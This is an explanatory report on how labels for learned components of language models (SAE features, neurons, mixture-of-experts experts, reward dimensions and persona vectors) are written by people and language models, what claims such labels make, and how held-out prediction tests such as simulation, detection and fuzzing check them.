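# Checking whether the labels on a model's learned components are true

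## What is labeled inside a model, and what does a label claim?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Training sets billions of numbers inside it, and no engineer decides beforehand what any one of them should stand for. So researchers who want to know what a trained model computes pick out a part of the network, watch what it does, and write a short description such as "deception", "closing brackets in LaTeX" or "prefers concise answers". In this report, a component is any learned part that gets such a description, and the description is its label.

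People then act on the labels. A developer may reduce the activity of a component labeled "deception", hoping to make the model more honest, and an auditor may treat activity in it as a warning. Both rely on the label, which is a hypothesis that a person or another language model wrote after seeing a limited number of examples.

### Activations and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has a list of numbers, its activations. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, the list is 2,560 numbers long. Each layer adds to these numbers, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

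A list of 2,560 numbers marks a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and a direction in that space is another list of the same length. Research on labels often uses two operations on directions. The first is the dot product h · v, which measures how far the activations h lie along a direction v by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The second is steering, which pushes the activations along v by replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push.

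Both rely on the assumption that a property of text, such as being in French, corresponds to a direction. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, point out that even where this holds, a given method may not find the directions people have in mind. Some concepts also seem to need several directions at once.

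### The components that get labels

Neurons, the individual computing units of the network, are the obvious components to label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) describes a model's work as a series of transformations spread over many neurons. A concept need not correspond to any single neuron, so much of the field moved on to other components. That move may have been too hasty, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, are as sparse a set of building blocks as the most popular replacement.

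That replacement is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It has two halves. An encoder turns the activations h, a list of d numbers, into a longer list z = f(h) of m numbers, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as ĥ = b + Dz, where b is a fixed offset and D is a dictionary of m directions. A common training objective is to make

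‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z)

as small as possible on average. The left-hand term is the error of the reconstruction, Ω(z) is a penalty that grows as more of z differs from zero, and λ sets the balance between them. One entry in the dictionary is a feature: a direction, together with a strength for each token. A feature is active on a token when its strength there is clearly above zero. The strengths have no natural unit, because doubling a direction and halving its strength leaves the reconstruction as it was. More important for labels, the objective contains no words. It rewards accuracy and sparsity, and any meaning is something a labeler, the person or language model that writes the label, adds later.

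In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, in place of a single feed-forward block. For each token, a small router scores every expert and picks the few with the highest scores. Those experts are active on that token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Developers use this design to save computation, since most of the network stays idle on any given token. The usual training procedure doesn't assign experts a subject, despite their name, so a label such as "medicine" or "Python code" is a guess about a division of labor that may not have emerged.

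A reward model is a network that scores answers, and developers use the scores to train chat models toward answers that people prefer. It usually learns from comparisons. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the score and σ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A single score hides its reasons. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, give the example of a fluent but inaccurate answer and a correct but incomplete one that end up with similar scores. Some reward models therefore compute several scores, the reward dimensions, and combine them. In the system that Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe, the reward for user i is a weighted sum,

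rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ¹φ¹(x, y) + … + λᵢᴶφᴶ(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, the φs are J dimensions that all users share, and the λs are that user's personal weights.

The last kind of component is the persona vector, a direction that stands for a character trait. Researchers compute it by taking the average activations over responses that show the trait and subtracting the average over responses that do not. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) started from a one-sentence description of altruistic responses and 50 moral dilemmas generated by a language model. It put each of five altruistic and five non-altruistic instructions in front of every dilemma, which made 500 prompts, and took the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. Many researchers also screen the responses with a judge, a language model that scores how strongly each one shows the trait. *Neural Transparency*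 (2025) kept responses to the trait-inducing prompts only if they scored above 50, and responses to the opposite prompts only if they scored below 50. Researchers then use the vector to measure the trait, by the dot product, or to steer the model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered with vectors for 53 traits, at strengths from 0 to 2.5.

### Found first, or built to fit

SAE features and experts have no names when training ends, and people label them afterwards. For persona vectors, researchers start with a named trait and derive the vector from it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says an attraction of this method is that it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language.

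Reward dimensions can be named before or after training. Shenfeld and colleagues trained theirs only to predict which answers users would choose. They then gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring answers on each dimension and asked it for a label. One of its labels was "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Wang and colleagues chose five names in advance: Accuracy, Compliance, Clarity, Coverage and Fidelity. Two language models rated 18,800 training responses from 1 to 5 on each, and the researchers fitted five simple formulas, called linear probes, to reproduce the average ratings from a frozen model's activations.

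The two sorts go wrong in different ways. If training produced the component, its description may be false, or no short description may fit. Even the boundaries between components can be partly arbitrary. Suppose one reward dimension measures conciseness and another formality, and a user weights them a and b. Now replace them with "concise and formal" (their sum divided by √2) and "concise and informal" (their difference divided by √2), and give the user the weights (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Every predicted choice stays the same. Shenfeld and colleagues note that their factorization is not unique in this way. They add a penalty on large user weights, which deals with the scale of the dimensions, but a rotation like this one leaves the penalty unchanged. They label the principal components, which are the directions along which the scores vary most. This is a sensible convention for choosing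 among the rotations, but users' choices alone do not favor it over the others.

When researchers choose a label first and build a component to fit it, the component may not match the label. Subtracting one average from another always produces a vector, whether or not the model has any unified representation of altruism, and that vector contains everything that differed between the two groups of responses, including length, tone and favorite words. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports that persona vectors for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, two schools of ethics that often disagree, pointed in nearly the same direction. Each vector probably consists mostly of something the two have in common, perhaps moral argument in general. Supervised reward scores carry a similar risk. In the rubric of Wang and colleagues, Clarity covers readability,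 organization and conciseness, and context appears in the definitions of both Accuracy and Fidelity.

Researchers can fix a false label on an SAE feature by replacing or removing the label, but if a persona vector doesn't represent its intended trait, they need to make a new vector from better contrasts.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about researchers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. He wrote that such a researcher is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and is the person most likely to be misled by the name. He advised calling the part "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

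SAE features happen to start out as McDermott recommended, with only an index number. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), for example, refers to its test cases as #22082 and #2932. Researchers add the label later, and anyone can remove it. A persona vector, by contrast, has a label such as "altruism" from the moment somebody writes the first prompt, so it is easy to use the label without meeting the burden of proof that McDermott wanted to impose.

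### Four claims in one label

Put the label "prefers concise answers" on a dimension of a reward model. A reader can take it in at least four ways.

The activity claim is that the dimension gives higher scores to concise answers than to wordy ones. The effect claim is that if somebody gives the dimension more weight and trains a chat model on the new total, the chat model's answers become more concise. The specificity claim is that the dimension concerns conciseness and not a related property, such as shortness, informality or a lack of caveats. The use claim is that when the unmodified reward model prefers the more concise of two answers, this dimension is part of the reason.

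One of these claims can easily be true when the others are false. Suppose the dimension only counts tokens and scores shorter answers higher. The shorter of two ordinary answers is often the more concise, so the activity claim passes a test on ordinary pairs. A pair in which the shorter answer leaves out half of what the user asked for would show that the specificity claim is false. The effect claim is probably false too, because a chat model trained to maximize this score would drift toward one-word replies, which hardly anyone would call concise in the sense of saying what is needed in few words.

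The effect claim can also be true while the activity claim is false. For example, a direction inside a chat model might make the token that ends an answer more likely. Pushing the activations gently along it would trim the rambling from the end of long answers, as one would expect from the label. In the unmodified model, however, the direction might be active at the end of every answer, long or short, so nobody could use the label to predict when it is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) collects earlier findings of this general kind for SAE features. Some interventions changed behavior in ways that could not be predicted from the activating texts, and some features with the desired effect on output did not stand out by their activity.

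The use claim depends on how the model combines its dimensions. ArmoRM, an earlier reward model that Wang and colleagues discuss, has 19 attributes and a gate that sets their weights according to the prompt. If such a gate gave a conciseness score almost no weight on nearly all prompts, the score could be accurate and specific, and raising its weight by hand could have the effect the label promises, but the score would have almost no effect on the model's verdicts in normal use. In Wang and colleagues' own system, the final reward is the plain average of five scores, so each score is guaranteed to contribute one fifth of its value, though it remains open whether "Clarity" measures clarity. This guarantee covers only the final average, because the network that supplies the activations was frozen before the probes existed and computes the same activations without them.

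Researchers usually conclude that a language model uses a component if changing the component changes the output as expected. Lamsiyah and colleagues, building on an argument by Makelov and colleagues, use a three-number example to show why that conclusion does not follow. Suppose the model's output is the sum of the second and third numbers in its activations. The activations are (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, so the outputs are 1 and 0. The third number accounts for the entire difference between the outputs. The first number differs between the inputs but does not affect the output, while the second could change the output but is zero on both inputs.

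Now suppose we take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and copy into B the amount of v that A contains. B becomes (1, 1, 0), and its output rises from 0 to 1, matching A's output. If A were a request for a concise answer and B a request for a long one, v would look like the model's conciseness direction, because it tracks the request and copying it switches the behavior. But the edit worked by moving a signal from a number that doesn't affect the output into one that is normally zero. The third number, which determines the output in the unmodified model, never changed. Lamsiyah and colleagues constructed this example as an illustration and do not suggest that all trained SAEs behave this way.

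Removing a component can also lead to the opposite mistake, of concluding that the model doesn't use it when it does. The output may stay the same because another component takes over. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports three features in a small Qwen model that could each stand in for the others. Suppressing all three together removed the content from recipes and instructions for changing a tire, leaving only their grammatical structure.

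One comparison gives a rough idea of how far the claims diverge in practice. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked whole SAEs by how interpretable their features were and again by how well the features worked for steering. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was about 0.30, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings put about 65% of pairs of SAEs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The study compared SAEs rather than single features, so the relationship could be stronger or weaker for individual labels, but the result gives little reason to infer good steering from good descriptions.

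### What psychologists learned about specificity

Researchers most easily forget to test the specificity claim, and psychologists had the same problem with personality and intelligence tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a good test must show two kinds of validity. Convergent validity means that independent ways of measuring a trait agree. Discriminant validity means that the test does not agree too closely with tests of other traits. They argued that anyone who proposes a new trait means it to differ from the traits already in use, and has to show that it does.

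Their classic failure is a test of "social intelligence" from George Washington University, which R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, covering memory for names and faces, sense of humor, and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31 and with three parts of an ordinary mental alertness test at 0.29 to 0.48. Taken together, these correlations gave no sign of a separate trait of social intelligence, though the first set alone might have suggested one.

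To test a conciseness label in the same way, one can measure conciseness, shortness and informality, and see whether the component tracks conciseness more closely than the other two. The usual checks on SAE features often omit such comparisons. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) notes that established methods for selecting and validating features do not generally distinguish abstract features from those tied to particular tokens, so a feature labeled "conciseness" might instead be a feature for the word "brief".

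Campbell and Fiske also had a stricter idea of agreement than is common in work on labels. They called agreement between very similar methods "reliability" and reserved "validity" for agreement between methods that differ as much as possible. When two language models rate the same answers on the same rubric, their agreement is close to reliability. Ratings are also prone to the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. Campbell and Fiske cite an early study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. Any judge that scores one answer on five scales may produce the same pattern, and a reward model trained on those scores will learn it too.

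### How much evidence each claim needs

Lamsiyah and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to October 2026, turned such distinctions into a scheme for grading evidence about SAE features. A condensed version follows.

| Claim about a feature | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its description is right | Selected examples on which it is active | The description predicts activity on unseen texts, active and inactive | Hard negatives and counterexamples; the description separates it from similar features |
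| It predicts or diagnoses an outcome | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on held-out data, next to a relevant baseline | Generalization and calibration; rivals with equal supervision; checks for confounding and leaked data |
| It has a role in the model's mechanism | Features active together, or behavior changes without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Counterfactuals that vary meaning; controls for reconstruction error; tests of other pathways |
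| It gives control over a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with other abilities checked | Matched baselines and feature selection; robustness, side effects and persistence |

A hard negative is a text that resembles the ones that activate a feature but does not activate it. For a feature labeled "prefers concise answers", a hard negative might be an answer that is short because it is incomplete. The top row therefore covers the activity claim at the moderate level and the specificity claim only at the stronger level. The effect claim falls mostly in the bottom row, and the use claim in the row on mechanism. Each grade applies to one claim in one setting, so a paper can have stronger evidence that a feature controls a task and weak evidence that the feature's description is right.

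The scheme has no numerical thresholds, and the grade of "moderate" in the row on mechanism is generous. The three-number example would get that grade because a targeted intervention had the predicted effect, even though the use claim is false in that example.

The scheme also needs an adjustment for components built to fit a label. For a persona vector, the counterpart of "selected examples" is the set of responses used to make it, and the vector separates those automatically. If v is the mean of the trait responses minus the mean of the others, then the average of h · v is higher for the trait responses by exactly v · v, which is positive for any nonzero vector. The same would be true if someone had sorted the responses into two groups at random and labeled the resulting vector "altruism". Therefore, only responses that weren't used to make the vector can count as evidence for or against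 its label.

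## How are labels written, by people and by language models?

People wrote the first labels by hand. They looked up the texts or images that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote down what these had in common. This is too slow for a modern SAE, which can have hundreds of thousands of features for a single layer, so in 2023 researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 instead. As Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) summarize in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, GPT-4 read texts in which a neuron of GPT-2, a much smaller model, was active and wrote a short label. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the label. Most automated labeling still starts this way. Shenfeld and colleagues labeled their reward dimensions with a small version of this method.

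### From a corpus to a database entry

Paulo and colleagues released Delphi, an open-source library from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI for labeling SAE features in bulk. They first ran 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public corpus (a large collection of text), through the model in stretches of 256 tokens and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly. The choice of corpus limits which features can get a label. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in a layer were never active on this text. With the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active.

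For each feature, the program then picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the feature is active. It puts double angle brackets around the active tokens and lists their strengths after the snippet. In one demonstration, the brackets enclose "over the moon", and the three words have strengths of 5, 6 and 9. OpenAI's earlier format, as EleutherAI described it in July 2024, put every token on its own line next to its activation, so the labeler never saw an ordinary sentence. Snippets of 32 tokens are too short to show a pattern that spans a paragraph, and Paulo and colleagues leave features of that kind to later work.

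The labeler, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, is given the 40 snippets and told to describe briefly what they share. It may skip uninformative examples but must not list alternative interpretations, and its last line must be a label. Even a feature with no pattern therefore gets a label, and Paulo and colleagues rely on poor test scores to identify such labels. One of their features was active in "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility". Its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and later mentioned returns and reversals. A person might have written "going back", which is shorter and also covers the noun "return".

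Labels made this way cost only about $200 for a million features. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model at the time, did not score much higher than Llama's, and both scored about the same as a person's. When EleutherAI asked the labeler to reason step by step, it focused on irrelevant details and wrote vaguer labels. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may make better use of the extra steps.

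The last step is to store the label where others can find it. The main public collection is Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a component's label and examples. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It used OpenAI's data and code, and an early experiment collected labels from the public. In November 2026 Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million "community explanations". The site also hosts SAE features, including those that Paulo and colleagues labeled for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

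Neuronpedia's automated labels come from several methods, with names like "eleuther_acts_top20" and "np_max-act-logits". The names are clues to the evidence the labeler had. The first method evidently used the twenty strongest examples.

### Strong examples and weak ones

A feature's strongest examples usually look tidy, and a labeler who sees only those tends to write a clear, narrow label. Another method is to sort all the examples by strength, divide them into ten equal groups, and draw some from each. Paulo and colleagues report two features for which the sampling method made a large difference, with each method scoring better on one of them. The table gives detection scores, the share of texts that a judge, given only the label, correctly sorts into activating and non-activating. Guessing would score about 0.5.

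| Feature | Label from the strongest examples | Label from the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | The concept of a buffer, something that separates or shields (0.74) | Buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" (0.93) |
| "Leftovers" | Descriptions of food, often mentioning leftovers (0.89) | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity (0.54) |

In the first row, the weaker examples changed the kind of thing the label described. A feature that is active on "Buffy" probably responds at least partly to the letters, which a labeler who saw only texts about chemical buffers would not guess. In the second row, the weaker examples obscured a pattern that was clear in the strong ones, and the labeler described grammar instead.

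On average, labels written from examples across the whole activation range scored better in this study. But the test texts also came from the whole range, ten from each tenth, which favored those labels. EleutherAI had found the same advantage a year earlier and explained it the same way. Labels written from the strongest examples were better for ruling out texts that do not activate the feature, but worse for recognizing weak activity. An auditor who looks only at very strong activity can therefore use such a label. A developer who ablates the feature also removes its weak activity, and so needs a label that describes that activity too.

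A feature's strongest examples may not show what it represents. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* describes a probable case, feature 62551 of an SAE on Gemma 3 27B. The labeler saw the top five examples and wrote a label about Redbubble, a website that prints designs on T-shirts and other goods. The top three texts did mention Redbubble, but the fourth looked like the questions page of a shop selling honey, the seventh was a software release note, and the eighth was an article about an Indian forest bandit. EleutherAI leans toward treating weak activity as mostly noise, saying that weak activations tend to be less related to the "true" feature, especially in SAEs with small dictionaries. This assumes that the strongest examples show what the feature is about. But the honey text is hardly weak, since it ranks fourth in a whole corpus, so the three Redbubble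 texts may have come first by accident.

Neuronpedia runs live models so that users can enter their own text and see whether a feature is active on it. The reason given in *Announcing Neuronpedia* is that the texts that activate a feature most strongly can mislead.

### Labels for what a component promotes

All of these labels describe what triggers a component, but a labeler can instead describe what the component does to the model's output. For an SAE feature, the quickest way is to multiply its dictionary direction d by the matrix W that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest entries of Wd correspond to the tokens that the feature promotes. The calculation doesn't require a corpus, but it leaves out what later layers do with the feature, so it is most informative near the end of the network.

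EleutherAI gives an example from Pythia, a family of small open models, in which the two approaches disagree. One feature was active on prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation, and Llama at first found no interesting pattern in the words before them. The feature most strongly promoted the tokens "her", "she", "herself" and their variants. Given that list, Llama revised its label to include female pronouns. Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. It is active where such words are likely to come next, so the simplest way to describe when it is active is to describe what it makes the model write. They argue that this will be common. To describe such a trigger exactly, the labeler would have to reconstruct all the computation leading up to the feature, while the feature's effect may take only a few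 words to describe.

Labels based on activating examples can miss a feature's effect on the output, according to *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It cites a 2025 paper by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which proposed "output-centric" descriptions, for this point. Labels for neurons can have the same problem. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" both in a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and in an unrelated question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label, written from activating texts, does not mention John. Someone who looked only at those texts might think the neuron has two functions, though its output is the same in both cases.

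A label based on a feature's triggers describes when the feature is active, while one based on the tokens it promotes describes its effect on the output. The wording often leaves unclear which is meant. For example, "female pronouns" could describe a feature that is active on "she" or one that makes "she" more likely. Researchers at Anthropic avoid this ambiguity for at least some features by using "say" in labels that describe effects, as in "say a capital", and omitting it from others, such as "Dallas".

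### Labelers trained for the job

A general chat model has to infer a feature's meaning from examples. Meng and colleagues trained a labeler, SAEVerbalizer, that never sees any. They published it in August 2026. It receives a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:" and, in the middle of its own network, the feature's direction. During the last four tokens of the prompt, the system replaces the activations h at one layer with

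h′ = h + αn̄v̂,

where v̂ is the feature's dictionary direction scaled to length 1, n̄ is the average length of the activations at those four positions, and α is 0.2. This is steering applied to the labeler. Meng and colleagues then trained the layers after that point to complete the sentence with the right label, and left the earlier layers alone so that the direction would keep its meaning.

The "right" labels came from Neuronpedia, where language models had written them from examples that activated each feature. Meng and colleagues checked 200 of these labels by hand and found that only 23 belonged to a feature with a coherent pattern and described that pattern accurately, so they filtered the rest before using them. A judge looked at up to 12 examples per feature and rated how consistent the examples were, how specific the label was, and how many of the examples it fit. The largest training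 set had 48,000 pairs of features and labels that passed.

The best version of SAEVerbalizer, built on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with the Neuronpedia label on 52% of features it had not trained on, and on 56% of those that passed a stricter filter. The same model without this training agreed on under 2%. The standard for agreement was loose, since the judge accepted broader, narrower and closely associated concepts. But the labeler does seem to use the directions and not just recall familiar labels. When Meng and colleagues injected a direction for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, it wrote "love of coffee". Its labels were sometimes more precise than Neuronpedia's. For a feature whose most active token was always "forever", Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and SAEVerbalizer's was "forever".

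Meng and colleagues present SAEVerbalizer as a way to avoid superficial labels that only describe what the examples have in common, but its training data give reason for doubt. It learned to predict what another model would have written after looking at activating examples, so a perfect score would mean that it reproduced that model's labels, including the mistakes. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that it may inherit errors. Its input is the direction that a feature adds to the reconstruction, but it learns to describe when the feature is active, which depends on the encoder. The direction often indicates when the feature is active, but it may not for a feature like the one that promotes female pronouns. Because the filter removed features without a clear pattern, SAEVerbalizer was also never trained on the messy features that an unfiltered SAE contains.

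In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from those words, so they don't need reference labels.

### One label for several jobs

If a component has two functions, Delphi's rule against listing alternatives forces the labeler to drop one or find a vague phrase that covers both. Researchers long believed that most neurons had more than one function, and this belief was a main reason for building SAEs.

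In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had been wrong. Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 labeling project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls that the project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. For the newer model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

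A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In most current models, a neuron computes two numbers from the activations h, passes the first through a function that is close to zero for most negative inputs, and multiplies the results:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h).

The second factor can be positive or negative, so the activation a can be too. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the neuron adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. When a is negative, the neuron adds a multiple of −w, which promotes different tokens from w. The neuron that adds "John", for example, does so when its activation is negative. A single label would therefore have to cover two opposite effects, and a labeler that saw only examples with positive activations would miss one of them.

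Cammarata's percentages come from preliminary audits, and he warns that they depend on how much weak activity one counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to cover "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this spread to related text recursive generalization. Whether the neuron then has one function or three is partly a matter of taste. The label "the letters iy" would be wrong for some of the texts that activate it.

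A companion study by his colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives the estimate a firmer basis. It grouped each neuron's activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by which earlier neurons had caused them and which later ones used the result. Most neurons had a single group, or one whose causal effect far outweighed the others. Some had several meanings, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second use for tornadoes. Weak activations also mattered little in this model, since removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in its experts raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. They may matter more in other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models and found that models in the Gemma 3 family had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons on each token to stay within the same 2.9%.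 In those models, a label that fits only the strongest few percent of activations leaves out more of what the neuron contributes.

Cammarata also co-wrote the Goodfire study, so the two are not independent. Shone and Dunlap's work is separate but addresses a narrower question. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have a long and varied list of triggers, since this finding is about what it adds on a particular occasion. Together, the studies support giving a neuron two labels, one for each sign, and noting a second function where there is one. These results may not apply to SAE features. In 155 of the 200 features that Meng and colleagues checked, even the strongest examples had no clear pattern in common.

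Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a story in MIT Technology Review. One of the essay's best-known cases is a neuron in an early image model that reacted to both cats and cars. Researchers treated it as a textbook example of a neuron responding to two unrelated things, but Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape found in both. If so, the neuron needed one better label, not a second one. But people can nearly always think of something that an odd pair has in common, so the label "V shape" is justified only if the neuron also reacts to V shapes on other objects.

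## Does the label predict when the component is active?

If a label is true, someone who knows only the label should be able to predict where the component is active in new text. Most tests of labels are based on this idea. Researchers set some text aside, give a judge the label but not the activations, and compare the judge's predictions with the component's real activity. The text has to be new because the examples the labeler saw may happen to have something in common.

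*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests labels by held-out prediction, drawing the labeler's examples and the test examples from separate sets of articles with about 500,000 tokens each. The test for each feature used up to 50 active examples, ranging from weakly to strongly active, and 50 random inactive ones. A Qwen model and a Mistral model both wrote labels, and each judged the other's. This is sensible because a model might interpret its own vague wording more accurately than another reader would.

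### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

OpenAI's 2023 project used a test called simulation. The judge reads the label and a text, and guesses how active the component is on every token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true activations, taken over all tokens of all test texts together:

r = Σ(a − μ)(s − ν) / √(Σ(a − μ)² · Σ(s − ν)²),

where a is a token's true activation, s is the judge's guess, and μ and ν are the averages of the two. A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the activations. Multiplying every guess by ten leaves the score unchanged, so the judge has to get the pattern right but not the units. A purely random sample of text would contain hardly any activity for most features, so researchers usually mix the texts with the highest activations with random ones.

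Paulo and colleagues argue that the main thing to predict about an SAE feature is whether it is active at all. They use the label as a yes-or-no classifier in two tests, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the judge gets the label and five texts in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each text. One demonstration uses a label about positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position", so a text about the tight end Rob Gronkowski should get a 1 and a text about a defensive end should get a 0. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are in brackets, and the judge decides whether every bracketed token fits the label. The brackets enclose the active tokens in some texts and the wrong tokens in others.

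In the main comparisons, each feature had 100 active test texts and 100 inactive ones, and the score was the share of the judge's answers that were correct. If the two groups differ in size, researchers use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on active texts and its accuracy on inactive texts. The median score for labels of Gemma 2 9B features was about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection.

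| Test | What the judge answers | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active is the feature on each token? | $3,600 or $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Does this text activate the feature? | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Do all the bracketed tokens fit the label? | $676 | 0.69 |

Paulo and colleagues estimated the costs for 100 texts per feature with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Simulation costs $3,600 if the judge can process a whole text at once, but this requires token probabilities that the providers of the best closed models did not offer. Otherwise the judge has to write out its guesses one token at a time. For the last column, people rated on a four-point scale how well 81 labels described the feature's activity in about 700 texts.

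Scores also depend on the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores than Llama on average, so scores of 0.6 from two different judges aren't directly comparable.

### When the tests disagree

Across 800 labels, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores and 0.73 with detection scores, but detection and simulation scores correlated at only 0.44. A label can be good for one of these two and useless for the other, because simulation depends on finding the right token and detection on finding the right text.

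For example, one feature of Gemma 2 9B had a label beginning "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing. The feature was active on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". A judge that saw brackets around "is" could recognize a linking verb, but nearly every English text contains one, so the label didn't help in choosing between texts. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could recognize a bracketed address, but it couldn't identify which part of the address activated the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test where possible, and these cases support that.

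A low score doesn't always count against a label. The feature that makes Gemma write words related to reputation scored only 0.6 on detection, but its label may still correctly describe its effect. Researchers have to test that by changing the feature and looking at the output.

Fuzzing also has a problem with its wrongly marked texts. In EleutherAI's first trials, in 2024, judges mostly failed to spot them. But *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that on Neuronpedia they are easy to spot without reading the label. In an active text, Neuronpedia's program marks only tokens with at least 30% of the peak activation. In an inactive text, it marks as many tokens as are active on average, including weak ones. On GPT-2, inactive texts therefore had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9.

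Chen wrote a rule that answers "no" whenever a text has the number of marks that the program gives to inactive texts. Its balanced accuracy over 500 features was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same labels. The rule needed that number in advance, but a version that used only the marks still got 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the judges. Chen found no sign that the judges were counting marks, and removing the clue didn't change the Llama judge's scores. The published scores may therefore be sound for ranking labels. But a score of 0.84 on this test is not by itself evidence for a label, because a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher.

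### Rare features and false alarms

In all these tests, the component is active in a much larger share of the texts than it would be in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data they collected. This difference greatly affects what a good score means.

Suppose a judge given the label correctly classifies 90% of active texts and 90% of inactive ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, it scores 0.9, and 90% of the texts it accepts activate the feature. Now suppose the feature is active in one text per thousand, and the judge sees 100,000 ordinary texts. It accepts 90 of the 100 active texts and 9,990 of the 99,900 inactive ones, so only about 0.9% of the 10,080 texts it accepts activate the feature.

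In general, if a share p of texts is active, and the judge accepts a share s of the active texts and a share f of the inactive ones, the share of accepted texts that are active is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

This share is called the precision, and s is called the recall. When p is small, the precision depends almost entirely on f. For the component to be active on half of the accepted texts in the example above, f would have to fall from 10% to about 0.09%.

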